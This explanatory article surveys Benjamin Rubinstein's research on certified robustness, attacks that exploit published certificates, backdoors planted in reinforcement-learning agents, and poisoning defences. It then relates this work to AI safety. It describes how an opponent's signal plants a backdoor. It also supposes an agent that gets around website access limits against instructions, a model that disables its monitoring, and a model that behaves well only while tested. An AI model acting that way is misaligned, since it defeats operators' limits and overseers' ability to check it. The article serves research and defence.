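The researchers tested this on restaurant and business reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with methods that use a fixed rate, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, while accuracy fell by 0 to 2%. The gains were greatest for long texts. The median number of altered texts that a certificate covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That is equivalent to only about five extra edits, because the model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and allowing one more edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

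Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning, as the researchers acknowledge. Adding "not" to a review can reverse its meaning with a single edit. If the certified radius is at least one, the classifier is guaranteed to give the edited review the original label, even though that label is now wrong. A complete paraphrase may keep the meaning but fall far outside the radius.

### Certified wrong answers

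Rubinstein co-wrote a much broader criticism of certificates, led by his Melbourne colleague Andrew Cullen. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers describe certificates misleadingly. A certificate gives a distance within which the label cannot change. Researchers usually call this a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only if the current label is correct and nobody has tampered with the input. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may guarantee that small changes will not restore the correct label.

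Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label a probability of 0.75. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothing formula would give every image a certified radius of about 0.34. If the images were split evenly among ten classes, 90% of these certified answers would be wrong.

Researchers usually avoid this problem in experiments by not counting certificates for wrong answers. In the tests of AdaptDel, for instance, a wrong answer was given a radius of zero. But that requires knowing the right answers, and anyone who knew them wouldn't need the classifier. The problem also occurs outside artificial examples. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already shown that an attacker can make changes too big for the original image's certificate to cover, and so produce adversarial examples with large "spoofed" certificates of their own.

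Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker need not measure changes the way the defender does. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A certificate with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 covers every attack that changes each value by no more than $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.012, which is about three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who changes every value by 0.02 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.1, well outside the certificate, though a person might not notice the difference. Rotating the image slightly may also take it outside, because many pixels change at once.

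For these reasons, they write that today's guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security", especially for users who don't know the technical details. They think the only reliable information a user can act on now is that an input has no certificate. They also want researchers to explain what a given radius means for a particular kind of data, since a radius of 2 might contain many other genuine images or none. To make certificates usable outside research, they recommend fairer comparisons of how much computing methods require, more realistic test data, and shared open code that others can check, like that of the privacy project OpenDP.

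### How publishing certificates helps attackers

An earlier paper by much the same team, *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), identified a more direct danger, that attackers can use the certificates they see. An attacker can use a certificate to rule out a region where searching is pointless. Once an altered image has fooled the classifier, its certificate shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the original without losing the wrong label. The final alteration is smaller and so harder to detect.

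They tested this on digits, small photographs and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the alteration by 11% for digits, 12% for small photographs and 52% for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure probably overstates the improvement, since it counts only successful attempts. The new attack succeeded on 52% to 63% of ImageNet images, depending on the noise level, while a standard gradient attack succeeded on 82% to 91%. The standard attack's successes may therefore include harder images that needed larger changes.

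None of this breaks a certificate, because every adversarial example lay outside the original image's certified region, as the mathematics guarantees. For small photographs, the new attack typically needed changes about 56% larger than the certified radius. Defenders can also use this gap to see how much room the certificates have to improve.

The team advises organisations to keep certificates confidential. Organisations also need to withhold the label probabilities, because anyone who has those and knows $\sigma$ can calculate the radius. Even with only an estimate of $\sigma$, the attack outperforms other attacks. This advice is a little awkward for Rubinstein, who co-wrote the 2011 recommendation to assume that attackers know the algorithm. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but the attacker can still train a substitute model, much as Rubinstein and Han did in 2017.

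### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already defended this kind of research. ($\ell_p$ denotes a family of distance measures that includes Euclidean distance.) They accept that real attackers need not keep to small changes, but regard resistance to such changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. Nobody has formally defined when two images mean the same thing, whereas researchers can state and prove guarantees about distance. Mangal and colleagues also argue that certificates offer a way out of the cycle in which each new defence lasts until somebody designs an attack for it.

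This is a good answer to the complaint about different measures of change. A model that fails under tiny Euclidean changes is insecure whatever else an attacker can do, so passing the test is necessary for security but not sufficient. This argument doesn't address the complaint about certified mistakes, though. Mangal and colleagues describe using certificates to have a model decline to answer when it can't certify an input. That fits well with Cullen's view that a missing certificate is the most useful signal, but the model would still answer when an adversarial example has its own certificate.

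In the position paper, Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to become complacent and neglect other defences. They offer no study of people using certified models to support this prediction. Such a study would be hard to do because, as Mangal and colleagues concede, few organisations have adopted certified defences. The concern about complacency is therefore a stronger argument against the way researchers promote certificates than against using them, and researchers could address much of it by stating clearly what each certificate covers.

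No direct reply to the position paper seems to have appeared by late 2026. Rubinstein kept working on certificates after co-writing it, and presented AdaptDel with his colleagues later the same year.

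## How his security view relates to the wider AI safety debate

In the wider debate, AI safety often means keeping very capable systems under human control, or making sure they pursue the aims their developers intended, which researchers call alignment. Rubinstein seems to use the term more narrowly. His Building 4.0 CRC profile gives his title as Professor in AI Safety and describes his research as the "security and privacy implications of AI". He doesn't appear to have published his own definition, so this reading is an inference from his work.

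ML Anthology's *Rubinstein, Benjamin I. P* lists 30 of his papers from 2008 to 2026, most of them about attacks, certificates or privacy. None has a title about alignment or loss of control. Two are about attacks on convoys of self-driving vehicles, where a security failure could also cause a crash. Others called such work AI safety before he had the title. In 2016, Kumar's page on the grant for his evaluation tool had the heading "AI Safety Research".

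The University of Melbourne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a response to a government paper on AI ethics, raises a broader concern. Rubinstein was one of more than a dozen contributors. Individual parts aren't attributed, but the passage on robustness cites a textbook he co-wrote. The contributors objected that the government had left robustness out. They noted that AI systems struggle to recognise a problem they were not trained for, and they wanted "practices that require human oversight and intervention". A system can fail in this way without any attacker. The passage doesn't discuss systems that resist correction.

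### Open letters and group statements

Rubinstein doesn't seem to have said anything in public about loss of control, extinction, superintelligence or a pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He isn't among the hundreds of signatories displayed first on the statement's web page, but more names follow. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It is unclear whether he signed that letter or the institute's letter on research priorities.

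None of this shows that he disagrees with the letters. Ian Goodfellow, who helped discover adversarial examples, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman both signed the extinction statement, so Rubinstein's career in security does not show whether he agrees or disagrees.

Rubinstein joined a 2023 open letter from the Kingston AI Group, 14 Australian professors of AI and robotics. *Australia can be a world leader in AI by 2030* (2023), from Deakin's Applied AI Institute, summarises the letter as a warning that Australia risks "losing control of this technology", which here refers to losing it to foreign companies and governments. According to Riley, in *Australia risks ceding sovereign control to foreign interests on AI*, the group wanted more training, locally owned AI companies and protection for important national datasets. The group cited an estimate that the industry would need up to 161,000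 more specialists by 2030. It also warned that without its own industry and expertise, Australia would depend on others even if it had the world's best regulation. Neither account of the letter mentions extinction or a pause in AI development.

### Outsiders, users and the model itself

An AI system can do harm because an outsider manipulates it, because its user misuses it, or because it acts against its instructions with no attacker present. Rubinstein's methods mainly address outsiders. Certificates limit what an outsider can achieve by altering inputs or training data, and differential privacy limits what they can learn about the people in that data.

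His methods help less with misuse, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud, and gets it, hasn't manipulated anything. If the chatbot refuses, the user may reword the request until it complies. This is called jailbreaking, and it is much like an evasion attack. A certified text classifier could help screen such requests, but its certificate wouldn't cover a complete rewrite.

A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a company gives an AI agent the harmless task of collecting public records from other people's websites, and tells it not to get around any site's access limits. When the agent meets a limit, it disobeys and finds a way past it because that is the quickest way to finish the task.

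A certificate wouldn't prevent this, because nobody has altered the input or the training data. A model that reliably worked around restrictions could receive a large certificate for that behavior, just as a classifier can for giving every image the same label. Rubinstein's way of thinking is more useful here than his methods. A developer can treat the model as the attacker and ask what information it has and what it can do. Under that approach, cutting off the agent's internet access during tests makes sense because it limits the harm whatever the model's goal.

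### Planting a backdoor in an agent

His group's closest work to autonomous agents is on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Developers often download agents that other people have trained and let their own agents learn by playing against them. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) showed that a downloaded opponent can plant a backdoor in the learning agent. The opponent can only make legal moves, and can't read or change the learner's program, observations or rewards. Broadly, the opponent gives a signal, then starts losing on purpose if the learner responds as the attacker wants. The learner picks up the response because it earns reward, and any later opponent who knows the signal can exploit that response.

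The researchers tested this on the Atari games Pong, Surround and Boxing, corrupting about 3% of the training data. The signal then worked between 31% and 91% of the time, depending on the game, the learning algorithm and the type of neural network. Networks with a longer memory of earlier play were more vulnerable. In Boxing, one such network responded to 91.3% of signals, compared with 35.0% for a network without that memory. An older attack reached 93.6% in the same game, but it required the attacker to construct the victim's behaviour directly.

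The damage depended on how often the opponent used the signal. In Boxing, the more vulnerable agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 67.9 when the opponent spent 10% of its time signalling, and to 13.1 when it spent 30%. The paper's headline figure of an 80% loss therefore depends on very frequent signalling, which might make the attack easier to notice. Retraining didn't remove the backdoor. After 128,000 extra steps against normal opponents in Surround, the signal still worked 69.5% of the time, down from 83.2%.

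Liu and colleagues argue that a user would struggle to detect the attack during training. In one version of Pong, though, the agent scored 15.3 against ordinary opponents after the attack and 18.9 without it, so a user with a clean run for comparison might have become suspicious. The downloaded opponent also needs extra code to track its rewards and switch between behaviours, so a careful inspection might expose the attack.

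With a backdoor of this kind, the agent plays normally until it sees the signal. Ordinary tests may therefore find nothing wrong, and when the agent later fails, an outsider's attack could be mistaken for the agent's own misbehaviour.

### A guarantee for how an agent behaves

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of experimenting for itself. This suits areas such as healthcare, where experiments could hurt people, but somebody may have tampered with the record. The researchers consider an attacker who corrupts whole recorded games during collection, and one who later alters individual steps. The defence certifies either that the agent will choose the same action in a given situation,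 or that its average total reward will stay above a certain level.

The second guarantee follows from differential privacy. Let $J$ be the average total reward after training on the clean record, $\tilde J$ the average after poisoning, and $b$ the highest possible total. An average of this kind can be built up from the probability of exceeding each level of reward:

$$J = \int_0^b \Pr(\text{reward} > x)\, dx$$

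Private training limits how much poisoning can change each of these probabilities, so it also limits the change in the average. Applying the privacy inequality at every level gives $J \le e^{\varepsilon}\tilde J + b\delta$, or

$$\tilde J \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta)$$

$\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have to apply to all the poisoned records together. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.69, the agent keeps at least half its average reward.

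To estimate these quantities, the researchers trained 50 copies of each agent with added noise. For the game Freeway, they could guarantee that the agent would keep at least half its reward even if 7.17% of the 976 recorded games, about 70, were poisoned. For Breakout, the figure was 2.05% of 3,648 games, about 75. They report 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA, an earlier method. Since 0.008% of 976 games is less than one game, the COPA figures presumably come from a larger dataset. COPA could certify rewards only for shortened games, with 400 steps in Freeway instead of the usual 2,000.

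The results for individual actions allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers matched the two methods for performance on clean data. In Freeway, an agent's action was safe against an average of 58.7 poisoned games, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the improvement was only from 6.6 to 7.6. The noise lowered the average Breakout score from 385 to 321 at the setting used for that comparison, and to 268 at the strongest setting.

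These figures may need rechecking. The paper cites *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023) for the form of its guarantee, but Saxena and colleagues later found the bound in that 2023 paper to be wrong, and it is unclear whether the error carries over. As it stands, the defence also doesn't cover the backdoor attack, because it protects a fixed record and that attack happens during live play. Both papers study fairly simple agents in games and simulations, which are very different from a language model working on the web.

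### Whether researchers study the right attacks

In *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, the speaker argued that research on language models needs better threat models. Rubinstein would presumably agree, but the rest of the argument challenges his kind of work. The speaker thought the literature had focused too much on attacks that use advanced optimisation, since people can easily write harmful prompts by hand. The speaker also said that researchers had mostly ignored attackers who get what they want over several turns of conversation, and that they were counting some answers as successful attacks even though current industry policies allow them.

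Certificates for text are vulnerable to this criticism. A guarantee that covers a few edits to one message doesn't help much against somebody who spreads a request over ten messages. The speaker also considered it more urgent to study whether models pass on private information given to them during a task than whether they repeat their training data. Differential privacy in training protects only the training data, so even an assistant trained with strong differential privacy could still email a user's medical records to the wrong person.

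The worst case still matters when attackers can try repeatedly and need only one success, as Rubinstein argued in 2016. But that is a reason to study the worst a realistic attacker could do, which may have little to do with small changes to an input.

Security and safety researchers also disagree about what to secure and from whom. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from manipulation, which is Rubinstein's subject, or using AI to find and exploit flaws in other software. In debates about the most advanced models, it often means stopping foreign states from stealing them. A company could fully protect its model from theft and still sell a product that a malicious web page can hijack. Some security researchers worry that the focus on theft distracts from such weaknesses. Some safety researchers think work on today's products is too short-term to help with catastrophic risks from far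 more capable systems. The disagreement depends partly on whether the weaknesses of current models will persist in later ones, which neither side can yet show.

### Testing a claim of low risk

Rubinstein's test for privacy frameworks, which requires a threat model and a security property, would also suit claims about misaligned models, though he doesn't seem to have made this comparison himself. Suppose a developer claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. If the developer's tests would give much the same results whether the risk was low or high, they are weak evidence for the claim.

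A claim of "low risk" is also hard to disprove before a catastrophe. A more testable claim would be that a model disables its monitoring less than once in every 1,000 chances to do so during a specified kind of task. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent tests would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a failure would be fairly good evidence for the claim, and a high enough failure rate would refute it.

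Such a result would apply only to tasks like the ones tested, and only if the model behaved the same way outside the tests. A model that could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over, much as the agent with a backdoor plays normally until the signal appears.

The developer might instead argue that the risk is low because its models can't yet do much harm. In Rubinstein's terms, that is a claim about what the attacker can do, and the developer would need to reassess it with each more capable model.
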